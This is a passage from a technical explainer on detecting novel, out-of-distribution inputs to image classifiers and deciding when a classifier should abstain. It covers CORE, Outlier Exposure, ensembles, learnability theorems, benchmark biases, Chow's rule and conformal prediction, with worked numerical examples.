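Only h∥ affects the logit of the predicted class, but Yang, Kim and Bahk found that known inputs of the same class also tend to have h⊥ pointing in a similar direction. CORE stores the average direction for each class, estimated from as few as 13 examples. It then computes the cosine of the angle between an input's h⊥ and the average for the predicted class. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

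Suppose a network has three features and the weights for cat are (1, 0, 0). A cat has features (3, 2, 0) and a dog has (3, 0, 2), so both have a cat logit of 3. The cat's h⊥ is (0, 2, 0) and the dog's is (0, 0, 2). If the average direction of h⊥ for cats is (0, 1, 0), the cosine between that direction and h⊥ is 1 for the cat and 0 for the dog, which distinguishes them.

CORE subtracts the mean of each measure on known data, divides by its standard deviation, and adds the results:

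familiarity = (L − mean of L)/(spread of L) + (C − mean of C)/(spread of C)

CORE adds an energy score, which is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the network's logits, to a cosine score, and treats an input as new if the total is low. Across the five combinations of network and dataset tested, the average AUROC was 80.6% for energy alone, 81.3% for the cosine alone and 84.9% for CORE. CORE ranked first on all three ImageNet networks but behind a combination of Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances on both CIFAR-100 networks.

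The sum flags an input if either measure is abnormal, according to Yang, Kim and Bahk, but this is only roughly true because very large logits can offset an unusual direction. The two measures are also not fully independent, since h⊥ still affects the logits of the other classes, and the reported correlations were 0.30 and 0.40. CORE performs worse on new classes that closely resemble known ones, since the leftover features of both may point in the same direction.

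### Training with examples of the unknown

The methods so far can work with a classifier that is already trained. Another approach changes the training, usually by adding outliers, which are examples from outside the known classes. Outlier Exposure trains the network to give every class the same probability on these examples. For a known example x of class y and an outlier x′, the loss with K known classes is

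loss = −log p_y(x) − c × (1/K) × [log p₁(x′) + … + log p_K(x′)]

With three classes, the bracketed average, with its minus sign, is 1.10 if the network gives the outlier a probability of one third for each class, and 3.02 if it gives probabilities of 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7%. Training therefore now penalises a confident label for a dog if the outliers include dogs. According to *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021), the related Objectosphere loss also shrinks the features of outliers towards zero.

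A more direct option is to add one more output, "unknown", and train it on the outliers like any other class. The probability that the model assigns to this class is then the novelty score. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey, argues that such a class is not enough on its own, because unknown inputs need not look like the examples that developers collected for it. A class trained on pictures of furniture, for example, may not cover dogs.

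In tests by Wang and colleagues, Outlier Exposure almost solved the small out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmarks but struggled on larger ones. They attribute its success on the small benchmarks largely to overlap between the training and test outliers. With a thousand diverse classes, it is hard to find training outliers that represent everything that might turn up.

van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, found a further cause. An extra class trained on the same outliers did not suffer the same decline, so the choice of outliers cannot be the whole explanation. Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere both shrink the features of outliers. When the outliers resemble a known class, training shrinks the features of that class too, and the network becomes worse at recognising it. An "unknown" output has the opposite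 effect. To give it a high probability, the network needs large differences between logits, which keeps the features large.

In one experiment, the known classes were handwritten digits and some outliers looked very similar to the digit 1. Networks trained with Outlier Exposure or Objectosphere accepted and correctly labelled between 58% and 89% of the 1s, depending on the score used, compared with over 96% for most other digits. On the hardest ImageNet test, an extra class did best when combined with PostMax, a score that also uses feature magnitude. The combination gained 8.3 percentage points.

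Some training methods don't need outliers. Adversarial Reciprocal Point Learning (ARPL) learns a "reciprocal point" for each class, meant to represent everything that is not in that class. Training pushes examples of a class away from its reciprocal point. An input from an unknown class should not be far from any of these points, so the novelty score is the negative of the input's distance from the farthest point.

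### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately for the same task. Its simplest use is to average their probabilities and compute one of the scores above. A second use is to measure how much the networks disagree:

novelty = H(average of the probabilities) − average of H(probabilities of each network)

H is entropy, which is higher the more evenly the probabilities are spread. Suppose one network gives a picture 98% for cat and 1% for each of the other two classes, while another gives it 98% for truck and 1% for each of the others. Each network's entropy is 0.11, but the entropy of their average is 0.74, so the disagreement is 0.63. For a picture of a cat asleep on a truck, both networks might give 50% to cat and 50% to truck. Their average then has the same entropy as each network, so the disagreement is zero.

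The method therefore separates ambiguity from novelty, as long as the training data make the networks give similar outputs for known inputs but leave their outputs free to differ for new ones. If all the networks learned to recognise cats by fur and ears, they may all classify a dog as a cat, and their disagreement will again be zero. Using several networks also multiplies the computation needed to train and run the system.

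### Comparing an image with lists of words

With CLIP and similar models, a user can apply softmax to the similarities between an image and the typed class names and treat a low maximum as a sign of novelty, but the result has the same weakness as ordinary softmax confidence. Some methods therefore add negative labels, which are words for things outside the known classes. If sₖ is the similarity to known label k, tⱼ the similarity to negative label j, and T a constant, the novelty score is the share of the total that goes to the negative labels:

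novelty = Σ exp(tⱼ/T) / [Σ exp(sₖ/T) + Σ exp(tⱼ/T)]

Suppose a picture of a dog has similarities of 0.25 to "cat", 0.15 to "truck" and 0.14 to "airplane", and T is 0.01. With only these three labels, "cat" gets over 99.99%. Adding "dog" as a negative label, with a similarity of 0.30, raises the novelty score to 99.3%, and the system rejects the picture.

Negative labels work only if one of them fits the new object better than any known label does. Users do not need example images, but they have to choose the words. A word too close in meaning to a known class, such as "kitten", would make the system reject real cats, while words chosen to be far from all the known classes may fit a dog less well than "cat" does.

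Listing every noun is unlikely to solve this, since Miller and colleagues found that longer lists of class names made such models worse on both known and unknown objects. However, they added the names as further known classes, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about negative labels chosen to exclude near-synonyms.

### Do better classifiers recognise more unknowns?

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) questioned whether specialised methods were needed. They trained networks on several small datasets using three methods, including ARPL and ordinary cross-entropy. A network's accuracy on known classes had a linear correlation of 0.95 with its AUROC for detecting unknown ones.

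They then tested a range of networks trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, using two sets of a thousand unseen classes each. The correlation was 0.88 for unseen classes similar in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. Among the ResNets, which share a single design, it was at least 0.99 for both sets.

This choice of classes also showed a problem with an earlier measure of difficulty. Scheirer and colleagues had defined the openness of a test by counting classes:

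openness = 1 − √[2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)]

A classifier trained to recognise three classes and tested on ten, including those three, has an openness of 1 − √(6/13), or 32%. Openness depends only on the numbers of classes, so it is the same whether the seven new classes are dogs and other animals or pages of text. Vaze and colleagues found that the choice of unknown classes affects performance much more than openness does.

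*Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?* used the correlation between accuracy on known classes and detection of unknown ones to improve an ordinary classifier. The classifier was trained for longer, with more varied images and with label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. The paper also replaced softmax confidence with the maximum logit. The improved classifier beat the best published figures on four of six benchmarks. The same training changes also helped ARPL, a specialised method, but left almost no difference between the two. Much of the reported advantage of specialised methods had therefore come from comparing them with a poorly trained baseline. On one dataset, averaging several networks raised both accuracy on known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones.

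Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate classifiers are less confident on unknown inputs because they are better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. But calibration concerns only known classes. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on cats, airplanes and trucks and still label every dog a cat with 98% confidence, so this explanation also needs an assumption about how networks respond to new inputs.

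Later results are mixed. Miller and colleagues found the same relationship for vision-language classifiers but no clear one for vision-language object detectors. Wang and colleagues found the relationship on small datasets, but on large ones the more accurate classifiers were worse at detecting OOD inputs. The DINOv2 experiment described earlier is another exception, since better features raised both accuracy and the rate of confidently accepted unknowns. Van den Bergh and colleagues found that, for networks trained without outliers, the benefit of a better score depended little on how the network was trained. Developers can therefore improve the classifier first and then choose a score, but accuracy alone may not be enough to detect unknown inputs.

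### What each method needs

A developer who receives a finished network without its training data can use only some of these methods. The third column covers examples from outside the known classes, except those that developers may use to choose settings or a threshold.

| Method | Known examples for computing the score | Outliers | Retraining | Novelty it is built to catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
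| Softmax confidence | No | No | No | Inputs that fit several known classes about equally |
| Maximum logit, energy | No | No | No | Inputs with weak evidence for every known class |
| OpenMax | Yes | No | No | Inputs with an unusual pattern of logits for the predicted class |
| Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours, Vendi score | Yes | No | No | Inputs whose features differ from those of known examples |
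| ViM, CORE | Yes, a small sample may do | No | No | Inputs with small logits or unusual leftover features |
| Outlier Exposure, Objectosphere, "unknown" class | No | Yes | Yes | Inputs that resemble the outliers |
| ARPL | No | No | Yes | Inputs that are not far from any reciprocal point |
| Ensemble disagreement | No | No | Yes, several networks | Inputs that separately trained networks label differently |
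| Negative labels | No | Words only | No | Inputs closer to a negative label than to a known one |

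## How far can these methods be trusted?

A novelty score detects a new input only if the input differs from known ones in whatever the score measures. Li and colleagues, who trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, argue that such scores cannot reliably recognise new classes because none of them measures novelty itself. Softmax confidence measures how sure the network is of its choice among known labels, and feature distance measures how unusual the input's features are. A new input, such as a dog, can get a confident label and have ordinary features, so neither score detects it.

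This argument shows that the scores can fail, but only experiments can show how often they do.

### Features that do not separate new inputs

The three-class network labelled 95% of pictures from known classes correctly. In Li and colleagues' plot of its features, dogs almost entirely overlapped with cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. This can also happen when a new class doesn't resemble a known one. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with nearly the same spread of confidence as for real trucks.

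Both networks were trained to tell apart very few classes, which does not require many features. Li and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. For each network, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both known and new images. Real detectors can't be trained on the new images in advance, so they treat the oracle's remaining errors as unavoidable for any score computed from the same features. One of their test sets was ImageNet-OOD, whose classes do not overlap in meaning with the thousand known ones. On this set, the oracle's AUROC stayed below 0.95 even with the features of the largest model, a version of DINOv2.

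The oracle is linear, so it gives a useful estimate but not a strict limit. Suppose a feature is close to 0 for known images and close to either −3 or 3 for new ones. No single cut-off on the feature's value separates the two groups, but its distance from 0 does. The Mahalanobis distance can use such patterns, so in principle it could do better than the oracle.

In practice the Mahalanobis distance did much worse, partly because it gives weight to features that don't help distinguish known images from new ones. Li and colleagues looked for the directions in which the features of both groups varied most, and kept the number of directions that gave the best result. This raised the method's AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. But when they kept the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD, detection became worse on Textures (surface patterns) and iNaturalist (photographs of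 living species). The features contained useful information about novelty, but a developer who doesn't know what kinds of new images the system will meet can't tell which directions to keep.

### Confidence scores in large networks

Li and colleagues also tested logit-based scores on 14 networks, with ImageNet as the known data. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, softmax confidence accepted 66.5% of new ones on average. Maximum logit, energy and entropy also accepted more than 60% on average. Guessing would accept 95%, so the scores did better than chance, but they failed to flag most new images.

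Results vary widely around the averages, depending on the model and dataset. On ImageNet-OOD, a ResNet-50 had an FPR@95 of 77% to 82%, depending on the score, while the largest DINOv2 model had one of 45% to 56%. On Textures, which is easier, the ranges were 52% to 66% for the ResNet-50 and 33% to 48% for the DINOv2 model.

Some errors come from ambiguous images of known classes. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects of several classes, which lowers the network's confidence in any one label. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, AUROC fell to about 0.6. Other errors occur when the network confidently labels an image of an unknown class. All the logit scores performed close to chance on pictures of striped patterns from the Textures dataset.

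They report a similar failure for text. They used BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its FPR@95 was about 95% on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions. This is weaker evidence against the scores, because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data. The captions differ from the training text, which is a covariate shift, but a system that accepts them may be right to do so.

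### Outliers, extra classes, ensembles and scale

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without Outlier Exposure. The network trained with it was better at detecting most sets of new classes, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It was also less accurate on known classes, and its accuracy on covariate-shifted pictures of them was over 10% lower, so it is more likely to mislabel the blurred cat. A lower weight on the outliers might reduce this loss of accuracy, but Li and colleagues used only the standard weight.

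One test of an extra "unknown" class used a network that had to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples for the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the unknown class, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

Li and colleagues object that ensembles can get worse at detecting new inputs as training data increase. Disagreement between networks reflects uncertainty about which parameters are right, and more data reduce this uncertainty. With unlimited pictures of known classes, the disagreement would disappear, even though an object from an unknown class would be as new as before. To illustrate this, they trained a final layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated the range of parameters that fitted the data. As they added training pictures, detection of new inputs got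 worse and approached that of a single network.

The experiment covers only a final layer on top of fixed features. Whole networks trained separately can fit the same large dataset and still disagree about unfamiliar inputs, because the known inputs do not determine the networks' outputs on all others. Vaze and colleagues found that averaging networks improved detection on one dataset, which also suggests that ensembles can help.

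Larger models and more varied training data helped more consistently. Across 54 networks, detection by softmax confidence generally improved with ImageNet accuracy, although results varied more among networks above about 75% accuracy. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes helps, but found that features improved very slowly on ImageNet-OOD. The best available score also remained well below the oracle for every model.

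They also object to using a density model of known inputs. Suppose known and new inputs follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the known inputs perfectly treats values far from 0 in either direction as unusual and has an AUROC of 0.86. A model with its mean far below 0 fits the known inputs very badly, but it treats larger values as more unusual and has an AUROC of 0.92. Similarly, when Li and colleagues deliberately made a density model of ImageNet features less accurate, it became steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD.

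What counts as new also depends on what the user wants to find. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of dogs and cats but divides the dogs into 1,000 breeds and the cats into ten. A model that learns how common each breed is will rate a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat. This does not help a user who wants to find animals other than dogs and cats.

### Replies to the criticism

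No score measures novelty directly, but a defender can argue that a score only has to correlate with novelty. The experiments partly support this. An FPR@95 of 33% is far better than guessing, and it came from a network that had learned many more features than the three-class network needed. The dog experiment was an unfavourable case, so it would be wrong to expect its AUROC of 0.537 everywhere.

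Another reply is that the alternative has the same difficulty. Li and colleagues recommend methods that try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different source. Bayes' rule gives this probability as

P(new | x) = π × q(x) / (π × q(x) + (1 − π) × p(x))

Here p(x) is the density of known inputs, q(x) is the density of new inputs and π is the share of inputs that are new. Examples of known classes provide information about p(x) but not about q(x) or π. Any method that uses only these examples must therefore rely on an assumption about new inputs, whether it estimates the probability directly or uses a feature distance. Direct estimation would still need this assumption but would make it explicit, which could help developers check it.

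Mathematical results on what a detector can learn suggest that the trouble is partly due to the difficulty of the task, though Li and colleagues attribute it to current methods instead.

### What learning theory proves

In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues examined in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether a detector could have the kind of guarantee that exists for ordinary classification. They considered collections of situations, where each situation has a source of known inputs and a source of new ones. Detection is learnable for a collection if some algorithm, trained only on known inputs, comes as close as we like to the best available rule in every situation when given enough examples.

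A mathematical proof shows that no algorithm can learn the best rule for separating known inputs from new ones in every possible situation, because the two may overlap. Suppose known inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and new ones between 1 and 3. An input of 1.5 could be either. The best rule accepts values between 1 and 2 if known inputs are more common and rejects them if new ones are. The training examples do not show which case holds, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both. When known and new inputs are equally common, even the best rule misclassifies 25% of inputs.

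A second theorem covers situations without overlap. Detection is still not learnable if three conditions hold:

- For every possible input, at least one of the available rules would reject it.
- There is no limit to how many different inputs a rule can accept.
- The rules have a finite VC dimension, which means that there is a largest number of inputs they can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way.

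Neural networks usually have a finite VC dimension, which is normally enough to make learning possible in ordinary classification. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, so the problem goes beyond choosing a threshold.

Even when new and known inputs never overlap, a detector may be unable to learn to tell them apart. Suppose every new input has the same value, such as 0.37, and known inputs can have any other value between 0 and 1. A detector cannot learn which value is missing from any number of known examples. If it accepts the whole range, it accepts every new input, and if it accepts only values it has seen, it rejects almost every future known input. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) used rules of this kind, which accept the whole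 range except one value, to disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough for learning whenever a perfect rule exists. They also showed that if a share α of inputs is new, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in every case without overlap between known and new inputs. With 10% new inputs, this limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error of accepting everything.

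Assumptions about the inputs can make detection learnable again. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of guarantee. Under the stronger, the developer knows in advance how many examples will be enough. Under the weaker, the algorithm eventually finds a good rule, but the number of examples it needs depends on the data and has no fixed limit.

| Assumption | Weaker guarantee | Stronger guarantee |
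|---|---|---|
| Known and new inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of at least a given size separates them | Yes | Only if known inputs lie within a region of limited size |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one group changes smoothly | Yes | Only if known inputs lie within a region of limited size |
| They do not overlap, and known inputs fill a convex region | Not with two or more features | Not with two or more features |
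| As in the row above, and known inputs have a density | Yes | Not with two or more features |

For the second row, if the gap is at least 0.5, the detector can safely accept anything within 0.5 of a training example. Suppose known values lie between 4 and 6. Four intervals of length 0.5 cover this range, and one example in each is enough. With ten features that each have this range, there are 4¹⁰ combinations of intervals, or about a million, and the detector may need an example in every one. The guarantee therefore does not ensure that a practical number of examples will be enough.

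Fang and colleagues found other sufficient conditions. For classifiers built from fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but the number of possible pictures at CIFAR-10's size is 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸. A more useful condition covers cases with only finitely many possible sources of known data. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each source, a single available rule is close to the best both on the known inputs and on every kind of new input that might come with them.

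These theorems concern worst-case guarantees, so they do not imply that detectors will fail on ordinary photographs. Garov and Chaudhuri think it plausible that existing methods work because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, but they leave this for others to investigate. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the known ones in both class and style, and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. In the three-class network, the features of dogs and cats overlap, so a detector using those features can't rely on a gap between the two animals.

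### How benchmarks mislead

If a benchmark's "new" images include known classes, it can make a detector look worse than it is. Suppose 20% of the "new" images show known classes such as cats, airplanes or trucks. A perfect detector would accept these as readily as any other known image. Its AUROC would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, and its FPR@95 would be 0.2 × 95%, or 19%. A detector that wrongly rejected the mislabelled images because of an unusual camera or background would score better. ImageNet-OOD reduces this problem by excluding classes that overlap in meaning with the known ones.

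Many tests also make detectors look better than they are, because the images of new classes differ from the known images in style as well. Wang and colleagues point out that pictures from Places, a collection of scenes, differ from ImageNet in both class and style. A detector may therefore score well because it responds to style, and then fail on a new class photographed in the same way as the known ones.

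Wang and colleagues built a larger benchmark that separates the two shifts. For semantic shift, they took new classes from a larger version of ImageNet, so that the known and new photographs have a similar origin. For covariate shift, they used known classes in corrupted photographs and in artistic forms such as cartoons and sculptures. They also introduced outlier-aware accuracy, which takes into account that a system should label a blurred cat correctly but may also need to detect that the picture is unusual. Outlier Exposure struggled on this benchmark, but scores that depend on the size of the features, especially the maximum logit, still did fairly well.

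Pretraining can bias even a carefully built test. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection used to pretrain some networks before their final training on the thousand known classes. Li and colleagues found that these networks were much better than similar networks at detecting the "new" classes, although their accuracy on known classes was nearly the same. The improvement would probably be smaller for objects absent from the pretraining data. The same caution applies to DINOv2, as it did to CLIP.

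Researchers can also overestimate a method by choosing its settings on the same new images they use to test it. In the experiment with selected feature directions, choosing directions with knowledge of the new images added over 10 points of AUROC, but directions chosen for one set of new images made detection worse on others. It is fairer to choose settings on one group of unknown classes and report results on another.

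### Adapting to new conditions

Semantic and covariate shift often occur together. Fog, for example, changes how known objects look, and an unknown object may appear in the same fog. Test-time adaptation addresses the change in appearance by updating a network on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. One common method, Tent, adjusts the network's normalisation layers to make its predictions more confident. This can also make the network more confident about unknown objects, so several newer methods try to identify those objects and treat them differently.

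In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) tested these methods on corrupted images, half from known classes and half from unknown ones. The table gives some of their results with CIFAR-10 as the known data and images of house numbers as the unknown.

| Method | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 0.779 |
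| Tent | 85.3% | 0.700 |
| SoTTA, which adapts only to confidently labelled inputs | 86.3% | 0.681 |
| UniEnt, which lowers confidence on inputs it judges unknown | 84.6% | 0.872 |
| Tent with a sigmoid output | 85.1% | 0.830 |

Tent and SoTTA made the network better at naming known objects but worse at detecting unknown ones. A sigmoid output gives each class its own probability, so all of them can be low at once. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid output considerably improved Tent's detection of unknown objects, with almost no loss of accuracy in this test.

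Even the best method required a difficult choice of threshold. Li and Shelhamer first chose the entropy threshold that gave UniEnt the best average of its results on known and unknown images. UniEnt then rejected about 90% of unknown images, but its accuracy on known images fell from 85% to 65% because it rejected many of those too. When they instead chose thresholds for accuracy on known images, the methods rejected almost no unknown ones.

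Results were much worse with ImageNet as the known data and ImageNet-O as the unknown. ImageNet-O contains natural images selected as likely to mislead classifiers, so it is harder than an ordinary sample of new classes. Under the most severe corruption, a ResNet-50 had an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.54 and an FPR@95 between 87% and 98%, depending on the adaptation method and the share of unknown images. Adaptation still helped with known classes, where the OSTTA method raised accuracy from 18% to as much as 40%. A vision transformer did better, with an AUROC of about 0.70, but its FPR@95 was still about 86%.

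The ranking of methods also changed between tests. SoTTA had the lowest AUROC with house numbers but the highest when the known images were artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, where it scored 0.78 and the next best method scored 0.57. A developer therefore cannot safely choose a method based on one benchmark.

### When new inputs are rare

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are new. It accepts 95% of known inputs and has an FPR@95 of 60%, slightly better than the average that Li and colleagues found for softmax confidence.

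| | Flagged as new | Accepted as known | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known inputs | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| New inputs | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Total | 50,350 | 949,650 | 1,000,000 |

Only 400 of the 50,350 alarms are correct, or 0.8%, and 600 new inputs raise no alarm. A flagged input is eight times as likely to be new as a randomly chosen one, but a person checking the alarms would still have to look at about 126 inputs to find each new one.

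Even with an FPR@95 of zero, only 2% of the alarms would be correct. If the system caught 400 new inputs, it could raise only 400 false alarms for half its alarms to be correct, so it would have to accept 99.96% of known inputs. Raising the threshold that far would usually let more new inputs through, and FPR@95 does not measure how many.

The same detector looks much better on a test set in which half the inputs are new, as in Li and Shelhamer's main experiments. Among 1,000,000 such inputs, it would raise 200,000 correct alarms and 25,000 false ones, so 89% of its alarms would be right.

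## When should a system decline to answer?

A system has to decide whether giving a label is better than declining to give one (abstaining). That depends on how likely the label is to be right and how bad a wrong label would be compared with an abstention. The system can make this decision without knowing whether the input is new, so even a detector that misses many new inputs can be useful.

### Chow's rule

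Chow worked out the best rule for this decision in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a correct label costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the most probable label has a probability p of being right, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Answering is at least as good as abstaining when 1 − p ≤ c, so the system should answer only if

p ≥ 1 − c

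With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. If a picture has an 85% chance of showing a cat, answering "cat" has an expected loss of 0.15, compared with 0.2 for abstaining, so the system should answer. If the system assigns 50% each to "cat" and "truck" for a picture of a cat asleep on a truck, either answer has an expected loss of 0.5, so it should abstain. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision here, so a system can learn when to abstain without estimating probabilities precisely.

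Some mistakes are worse than others. In an earlier paper, Chow (1957) gave separate weights to different errors, to rejections and to correct answers. Suppose a skin lesion has a 10% chance of being a melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The penalty is 10 for missing a melanoma, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for abstaining. The expected penalty is then 0.1 × 10 = 1 for answering "benign" and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for answering "melanoma". Both exceed the penalty for abstaining, so the system should abstain, even though "benign" is 90% likely to be right.

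Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the system abstains at each value of c. Suppose it abstains on 20% of inputs when c is 0.1 and on 10% when c is 0.2. Each of the additional inputs it answers when c is 0.2 has a 10% to 20% chance of getting a wrong label. These inputs make up 10% of the total, so they add between 1 and 2 percentage points to the share of all inputs that the system labels wrongly. This calculation, like the rule itself, needs correct probabilities.

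### When softmax confidence stands in for the probability

Most systems use softmax confidence as p. The dog's 97.6% score for "cat" is far above the threshold of 0.8, so the system answers even though the label cannot be right.

The substitution also causes problems with known classes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, also calls the rule inappropriate for confidence scores estimated from data. Separate thresholds can correct for a classifier that is too confident about cats in general, but they cannot distinguish a dog from a cat if the classifier labels both "cat" with the same confidence.

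The repair is to include the chance that the input belongs to a known class at all. A label from the list can only be right if it does, so

P(label is right) = P(known class) × P(label is right, given a known class)

Suppose an input has a 0.6 chance of belonging to a known class, and the system's confidence in its label is 0.95 if it does. The label then has a 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 chance of being right. Answering has an expected loss of 0.43, compared with 0.2 for abstaining, so the system should abstain. At this confidence, it should answer only if the chance of a known class is at least 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84. If that chance is below 0.8, the system should abstain however confident it is in the label.

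The 0.6 probability that the picture belongs to a known class depends partly on how common new inputs are. Suppose 10% of inputs are new, and pictures like this one are six times as common among new inputs as among known ones. The odds that it is new are 6 × 0.1/0.9, or 2 to 3, so it has a 60% chance of belonging to a known class. If only 1% of inputs are new, that chance rises to 94%. The picture's label is then about 90% likely to be right, and the system should answer.

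### Coverage and error

Developers often find it hard to quantify how harmful it is for a system to abstain, so they instead decide what share of inputs it should answer. In selective classification, they do this by setting a threshold on a confidence score, and the system answers only when its score meets the threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right.

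*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with a perfect ordering, which accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. If a classifier answers a fraction *a* of all inputs correctly, a perfect ordering has a selective accuracy of 100% up to a coverage of *a*. Beyond that, its selective accuracy is *a* divided by the coverage.

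Suppose a classifier labels eight of ten pictures correctly, and its two mistakes have the sixth and ninth highest confidence.

| Coverage | Selective accuracy | With a perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 83% | 100% |
| 80% | 88% | 100% |
| 90% | 78% | 89% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap between the last two columns to several causes. Some inputs are too ambiguous for anyone to label reliably, and some classifiers are too simple for the task. The score may rank wrong answers above right ones, the test set may be too small to set the threshold accurately, and conditions may change after training.

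Calibration does little to close the gap. The usual methods rescale confidence scores but barely change how they rank the inputs, and only the ranking determines which inputs the system answers at a given coverage. Calibration still matters when the developer fixes the cost c instead of the coverage. Chow's rule then compares the score with a fixed number, 1 − c, so the system needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking.

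### Combining uncertainty with novelty

Selective classification with OOD detection aims to reject new inputs as well as known ones that the classifier would probably mislabel. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for this combined task. Let a be the cost of rejecting a known input and b the cost of accepting a new one, which leaves a weight of 1 − a − b for mislabelling a known input. Let m be the probability of the likeliest known class, given that the input belongs to one. As before, p(x) and q(x) are the densities of known and new inputs. The system should reject x if

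(1 − a − b) × (1 − m) + b × q(x)/p(x) > a

The first term is large for ambiguous inputs and the second for unfamiliar ones. If b is zero, only the first term remains, which gives Chow's rule. Suppose a and b are both 0.1. An input with m = 0.95 and q(x)/p(x) = 0.5 gives 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.09, so the system answers. If q(x)/p(x) rises to 1, the sum is 0.14 and the system declines to answer. The system therefore needs more confidence to answer when an input is more unfamiliar.

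No fixed threshold on softmax confidence can replace this rule. Narasimhan and colleagues give an example in which all the known classes are always equally probable. With three known classes, softmax confidence is one third whether the chance of an unknown class is 1% or 99%, so any threshold either accepts all such inputs or rejects all of them.

Since q(x) is unknown, one version of the method replaces m and p(x)/q(x) with existing confidence and familiarity scores, respectively. The tests below used CIFAR-100 as the known data and mixed in an equal number of new images. The figures are areas under a curve of error against the share of inputs rejected. Accepting a new image counted three times as much as mislabelling a known one. Lower figures are better. SIRC is an earlier method that multiplies the two scores instead of adding them.

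| Method | House numbers | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.318 | 0.350 |
| Energy | 0.285 | 0.328 |
| SIRC, using leftover features | 0.270 | 0.355 |
| Additive rule, using leftover features | 0.204 | 0.461 |
| Additive rule, using the size of the features | 0.223 | 0.241 |

Some version of the additive rule had the best result on each set, but the version that used leftover features had the worst result on textures. With ImageNet as the known data, that version was the best method on five of eight sets of new images. On ImageNet-O it did worse than plain softmax confidence, scoring 0.378 compared with 0.325 (lower is better). The rule that is best in theory can therefore do worse than a simple one if its novelty score does not suit the new inputs.

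A system can also keep the two scores apart and answer only if the input passes one threshold for familiarity and another for confidence, as in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026). The paper grades such systems by F1, which combines the share of accepted inputs that the system labels correctly with the share of known inputs that it accepts and labels correctly. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, adding the best of the novelty scores to softmax confidence raised F1 from 57.0% to 59.2% on far new inputs, but only from 67.4% to 67.7% on near ones. F1 is computed with the best pair of thresholds for each test set, so adding a second score can never lower it.

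In a more realistic experiment, the thresholds were chosen with CIFAR-10 as the new data and then tested on handwritten digits. Using two scores gave an F1 of 26.0%, compared with 24.4% for softmax confidence alone. The best thresholds for the digits would have given 31.9%, so using the CIFAR-10 thresholds lowered F1 by more than adding the second score raised it.

### Conformal prediction

Instead of choosing between one label and none, a system can return a set of labels. Conformal prediction builds this set so that it contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%, whatever classifier it uses. It needs n labelled examples that the classifier did not train on, called calibration examples, and a measure of how unusual each example is with its label. A simple measure is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives the label. For a new input x, the method tries each label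 y in turn and computes

p-value of y = (1 + number of calibration examples at least as unusual as x with label y) / (n + 1)

The set contains every label with a p-value above α, the error rate that the developer allows.
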